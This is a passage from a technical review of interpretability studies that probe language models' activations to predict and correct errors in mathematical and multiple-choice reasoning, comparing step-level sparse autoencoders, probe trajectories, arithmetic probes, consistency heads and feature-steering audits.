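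The attention verifier was tested better in some respects. The researchers kept all solutions to the same problem on the same side of the split between training and test data. A verifier also can't score well on their metric just by recognising hard problems, because it has to find the wrong step among other steps of the same solution. The attention verifier adds only about 21 milliseconds, or 18%, to a 118-millisecond pass through the model.

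However, curvature also depends on length. If all edges had the same weight, the formula would give a curvature of 2 minus the number of neighbouring edges. For the edge from the last token of a text to the one before it, that is −97 in a text of 101 tokens and −197 in a text of 201. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the number of neighbours affects the curvature, but they didn't test whether adding the length of the text or the position of the step would help the verifiers as much.

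## Features that predict a wrong step and features that repair it

Zhao and colleagues' graph classifier evaluates a whole solution step, but it uses statistics that don't show what any feature represents. Researchers can describe the features of an ordinary sparse autoencoder (SAE), but each feature applies to the activation at a single token, which may be too small a unit for evaluating a step. In the step "12 − 5 = 7 apples are left", whether the 7 is right depends on both numbers and the operation, and whether the step makes sense depends on the problem. The activation at the 7 also contains a lot of information from earlier text, and the SAE has to use features to reconstruct all of it.

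In *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, a March 2026 paper published at ICML, Yang, Liu and colleagues produce one list of features for a whole step.

### Encoding a step given its context

Let $s_k$ be a solution step and $C_k$ its context, meaning the question and the earlier steps. The encoder $\mathcal{E}$, itself a small language model, reads both, and its activation at the last token passes through a sparse layer:

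$$h_k = \mathcal{E}(C_k, s_k)_{\text{last}}, \qquad \hat{h}_k = \text{ReLU}(W h_k + b)$$

A decoder then receives the context and the features $\hat{h}_k$ and reconstructs the step. The loss is that of an ordinary SAE, except that the reconstruction error is the decoder's error in predicting the step's tokens. Because the decoder has the context, the features need to hold only what the step adds. For example, if the step reuses a 12 from the question, the features only need to indicate which number to take.

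To check this, the researchers decoded the features of one step in the context of another. Three language models rated how independent the new text was of the original context, and every average rating was above 4.9 out of 5.

Yang and colleagues start the encoder and decoder from Qwen2.5-0.5B or Llama 3.2 1B and train them further on existing solutions, many generated by GPT-4. The features therefore describe how the encoder represents a step, not the activations of the model that wrote it. They are also not very sparse, with an average of 29% active in the Qwen version and 16% in the Llama version.

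### What the step features predict

Yang and colleagues trained small neural classifiers to predict whether a step was correct and whether it followed logically from its context. A program checked the numbers in GSM8K steps, while GPT-4o-mini judged the steps for MATH-500. The accuracies, in percent, were:

| Input to the classifier | Correct, GSM8K | Correct, MATH-500 | Logical, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
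| None (most common label) | 70.5 | 70.7 | 55.1 |
| Token SAE, last token | 72.4 | 86.8 | 60.6 |
| Token SAE, all tokens combined | 74.4 | 86.9 | 67.4 |
| Step-level features, Qwen | 78.6 | 82.7 | 76.6 |
| Step-level features, Llama | 80.6 | 86.2 | 71.9 |
| Activation before the sparse layer, Qwen | 72.3 | 74.5 | 70.4 |
| Activation before the sparse layer, Llama | 73.4 | 79.1 | 63.4 |

The step-level features predict correctness best on GSM8K and on logic, but ordinary token features do slightly better on MATH-500. The step-level features have the clearest advantage in predicting a simpler property, step length, which they predict to within about 2 tokens, compared with 26 to 32 for token features.

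The sparse features can't contain more information than the activation they come from, so their higher scores mean only that the classifier can use the information more easily.

Yang and colleagues infer that language models know at least partly whether a step is correct before they write it. The experiment can't show this, because the encoder reads the finished step first. The labels also apply to the steps the decoder writes from the features, not to the original steps. If the decoder turns a correct 24 into 25, the step is labeled "incorrect" although the original reasoning was fine.

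The predictions can help choose an answer when a model solves the same problem several times. A common method is to take the most frequent answer, but Yang and colleagues weight each vote by the predicted probability that the step is correct. If two attempts give 12 with a probability of 0.3 each and one gives 15 with 0.8, 15 wins by 0.8 to 0.6. With 16 attempts per problem, this raised GSM8K accuracy from 46.2% to 46.8% for Qwen2.5-0.5B and from 16.6% to 19.4% for Llama 3.2 1B. Weighted voting selects among finished answers, so it doesn't repair them.

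The paper tests the effects of changing features only through case studies. In one, swapping the features that differed between two steps also swapped their order of operations. But the decoder trained with the features wrote the new text, so the example doesn't show that the original model uses these features.

### Predicting a wrong answer from the first 5% of the reasoning

In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (May 2026), Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues tried to predict errors while a model was still reasoning, using seven open reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They trained a probe to recognise errors on human-labelled solutions from ProcessBench. They then ran it after every token of the models' own reasoning on GSM8K and on MATH, the larger set that MATH-500 comes from, to predict whether the final answer would be wrong rather than whether a particular step was.

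A probe that reads one token at a time jumps about too much to be useful, so this one keeps the highest value so far of each quantity it extracts. For a single layer, with $\phi$ a small network, its output after token $t$ is

$$u_t = \max_{i \le t} \phi(h_i), \qquad p_t = \sigma(w \cdot u_t + b)$$

where $\sigma$ converts the score to a probability. The full probe combines several layers. Suppose $\phi$ extracts two quantities, with the values (1, 0), (0, 3) and (2, 1) at three tokens. The running maxima are (1, 0), (1, 3) and (2, 3). With weights of 1 and −1, the score goes from 1 to −2 to −1, so it can fall as well as rise.

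The sequence of probabilities is called the probe trajectory. Chrabąszcz and colleagues describe it by properties such as its trend, its variance and how often it crosses its mean. A second classifier uses these properties to predict whether the final answer will be wrong.

The probe's last value alone gave an AUROC of 66 to 76 on MATH and 31 to 76 on GSM8K, depending on the model. Using the whole trajectory added 6 points on MATH and 20 on GSM8K when the second classifier was trained on the same dataset. Some of the gain on GSM8K may be trivial, because reversing the scores of a probe with an AUROC of 31 would give 69.

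The second classifier came close to its best performance when given only the first 5% of the reasoning. However, that cutoff depends on the total length of the reasoning, which is known only after the model has finished. When the researchers instead gave the classifier a fixed number of tokens, its performance was still improving at 4,000 tokens.

The two results differ because the solutions vary sixfold in length. The first 5% of a 2,000-token solution is 100 tokens, while the first 5% of a 12,000-token solution is 600, so a classifier that can estimate the length of the excerpt can also estimate the length of the whole solution. The classifier can probably estimate the excerpt's length from several of its inputs, including the number of peaks in the trajectory. Models tend to write more on hard problems, so length alone could predict some of the errors.

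The signal also transfers poorly between datasets. On GSM8K, a second classifier trained on MATH scored 18.7 points lower than one trained on GSM8K. The loss in the other direction was only 3.3 points, but the score had less room to fall. The method transferred somewhat better within MATH. When the researchers left one of seven subject categories out of the training data, the trajectory still added an average of 6.3 points in the omitted category.

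Such an early signal probably reflects the difficulty of the problem more than a mistake, because the model often hasn't made one yet. The second classifier's input also includes the probe's response to the question, before any reasoning. But a model could choose a wrong approach in its first sentences, and Chrabąszcz and colleagues suggest that MATH problems may cause such early failures. As with the graph classifier, comparing right and wrong attempts at the same problem would help distinguish these explanations. Researchers would also need to check the labels, because one model often gave GSM8K answers in the wrong format, which counted as errors.

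### Reading both the right digit and the wrong one

In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) come closer to detecting the mistake itself. They trained one probe to read the digit a model is about to write and another to read the correct digit. If the probes disagree, the model is probably about to make an error.

They used the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B on sums of two three-digit numbers with results below 1,000. Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time, and most of its errors are in the hundreds digit, so the probes predicted only that digit from the activation at "=". For 478 + 322 = 800, the first probe might output 7 and the second 8. The dataset had 800 sums, and the model got half of them wrong.

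In the last layers, both probes were over 90% accurate. Because the model was wrong half the time, the second probe must have found the correct digit for at least 80% of the wrong answers. Wen and colleagues' probe recovered only 32%, but on much longer sums and with far fewer errors to learn from. A probe that placed the ten digits on a circle did as well as a larger neural network, while one that placed them on a line failed.

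Sun and colleagues considered whether their second probe might be doing the addition itself. Other probes could already read the operands' digits at layer 5 with 88 to 100% accuracy, but the correct result became readable only in much later layers. The probe therefore probably didn't just add copied digits, although the later layers could combine the operands in a form that is easier to add. Sun and colleagues themselves conclude only that the activation holds partial, noisy information about the result.

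Most detectors built from such probes were over 90% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. Detectors trained on plain sums were still about 85% accurate on GSM8K word problems that need only addition, with each step written as an equation. This transfer is easier than the one between GSM8K and MATH, because the operation stays the same and the equations have a fixed format. Difficulty could still explain part of the result, since both probes may be less reliable on hard sums and so disagree more often.

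To repair errors, Sun and colleagues added a message such as "That step looks suspicious" and had the model redo the step. Their detector flagged 200 of 685 steps, of which 178 were wrong. The best messages corrected 21 of the wrong steps (11.8%) and left all 22 correct steps unchanged. In the remaining cases, the model repeated its error or made a new one, even though a probe can often decode the correct digit. Since redoing the correct steps did no harm, the researchers could perhaps have had the model redo every step, without using a detector.

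### Models that can compute a sum but not check it

Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, found a possible reason why models fail to use a result they can compute. They gave four small models short word problems with a solution and had them complete a statement about whether it was valid. The models had 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, and all the sums were of two single-digit numbers. For 7 + 5, the solutions could contain three kinds of error:

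- a wrong result, as in "7 + 5 = 14, so Ana has 12 apples"
- a wrong final answer, as in "7 + 5 = 12, so Ana has 14 apples"
- the same wrong number in both places, as in "7 + 5 = 14, so Ana has 14 apples"

The researchers scored the models on pairs of solutions, one correct and one incorrect, and counted a pair only if the model judged both correctly. For the first two kinds of error, average scores ranged from 59% for Qwen2.5-1.5B to 99% for its math version. For repeated errors, Qwen2.5-1.5B's score fell to 12%, and the other models also did badly, yet all four could complete the equations correctly every time. Repeated errors are the most natural kind, since a model that writes 14 as the result of a step will normally continue with 14.

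Bertolazzi and colleagues used patching to show that the verdict depends heavily on attention heads in the lower and middle layers that compare the two written numbers. They call these consistency heads. When they replaced the activations of six of these heads with activations from a solution with an error in only one place, Qwen2.5-1.5B began to detect repeated errors too. This confirms that the heads influence the verdict, but it does not repair the model's error detection, because the signal of an error comes from another prompt.

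A probe could read the correct sum only in the higher layers, after this comparison. An attention head reads the residual streams of earlier tokens as they are at its own layer, so a head in layer 12 cannot use a sum that first appears around layer 20, even at a later token. If the model writes the sum down, the sum becomes part of the input and is available from the first layer.

To give the early layers the computed result, Bertolazzi and colleagues copied information from a late layer to an early one. In the example, Qwen reads 14 as two tokens, and at the 1 it is already predicting the next digit, which should be 2. The researchers added the layer 22 activation at the 1 to the layer 1 activation at the 4, which presumably gave the early layers both the computed 2 and the written 4. Accuracy on repeated errors rose by about 81 percentage points, and accuracy on errors in the result alone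 did not fall markedly. Simply making the model output "invalid" more often would not have raised this score, because the model also had to label the correct solution in each pair as valid.

This is strong causal evidence, and the information comes from the model's own computation. But the intervention moves a whole activation instead of a feature, and it corrects the model's judgement of a step, not the step itself. The experiment also doesn't show whether larger models have the same gap.

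### Changing features that predict wrong answers

Zhao and colleagues corrected two steps by changing transcoder features, but we can't judge from two cases how often such repairs work. The largest test of predictive features is *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, an October 2026 audit by Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues. It uses eight multiple-choice datasets on subjects such as science, medicine and general knowledge, so its results apply to written mathematics only by analogy. A model chooses an answer letter in a single token, whereas correcting a solution step can mean changing an operation, several numbers and everything that follows.

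The format makes small effects measurable. Let $z_{\text{correct}}$ be the logit of the correct letter and $z_{\text{wrong}}$ that of the strongest wrong one. The margin is

$$m = z_{\text{correct}} - z_{\text{wrong}}$$

and the model is right when $m$ is positive.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues extracted SAE features from the 1- and 4-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3. At the last token of the prompt, classifiers using up to 1,000 features distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 71.5.

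The researchers then removed features that mainly reflected the format or content of the questions. They asked each question with three prompt templates and four orders of the answers, and scored every feature on how much it depended on the letter of the correct answer, the template, the answer order and the text. They rejected a feature if it ranked in the top fifth on any of the four scores. This filter is strict, since it would reject 59% of features by chance if the four rankings were independent ($1 - 0.8^4$). This filter and other criteria reduced about 81,000 candidates to 2,205. From the 300 with the strongest predictive evidence, the researchers chose 55 whose directions aligned strongly with the difference between right and wrong answers. Of these 55, 26 still had a tag for an artefact or a semantic pattern.

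They changed these features one at a time, setting them to zero or to their average, or strengthening them. As a control, they did the same to randomly chosen active features. The results for changes at the question and the answer options were:

| | Selected features | Random features |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of the change in margin | 0.187 | 0.146 |
| Interventions | 41,280 | 28,545 |
| Wrong answers that became right | 35 | 8 |
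| Right answers that became wrong | 36 | 13 |

The selected features influence the model's preferences somewhat more than random ones and correct a larger share of wrong answers. But they also turn about as many right answers wrong. The 35 corrections come from only 14 feature-prompt pairs, because the researchers tried five changes on each pair. Answers rarely flip because the shifts are small. For example, a margin of −1.5 is still negative after a shift of 0.187, so the answer stays wrong.

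Even the larger shift is uncertain, because after Nourbakhsh and colleagues adjusted for the size of the intervention and other differences, it remained clear only for changes at the answer options. At the last token of the prompt, the selected features moved the margin less than random ones did. The direction of a feature's effect also varied with the template and the order of the answers, and was not detectably more consistent than for random features.

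The audit includes an adapted version of HalluSAE, a method for finding features linked to false statements. Its features predicted errors with an AUROC of 77.5, but random sets of 100 features reached 76.1, so the choice of features mattered little for predicting errors in this setting. The HalluSAE features moved the margin by 1.76 on average, more than ten times as much as the selected features at the same token. But they didn't correct significantly more answers, and over 95% of them failed the filter for artefacts in every setting that used them. Many may be general signals of style or format, like the word cues that Ma and colleagues found in supposed reasoning features.

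### Prediction and influence compared

The table sorts the five studies by whether a signal predicts the model's errors and whether changing that signal inside the model affects its behaviour. Studies in the right-hand column did not demonstrate such an effect, though one may exist. Sun and colleagues' study is in that column because they corrected steps by changing the text, not the activations.

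| | Changing it affects behaviour | No effect demonstrated |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicts errors** | Nourbakhsh and colleagues: SAE features shift answer preferences but correct no more answers than they spoil | Yang and colleagues: step-level features predict correctness<br>Chrabąszcz and colleagues: probe trajectories predict wrong final answers<br>Sun and colleagues: probes predict wrong sums |
| **Prediction of the model's own errors not tested** | Bertolazzi and colleagues: consistency heads control the verdict on a solution, and a late activation added to an early layer corrects it | None of the five |
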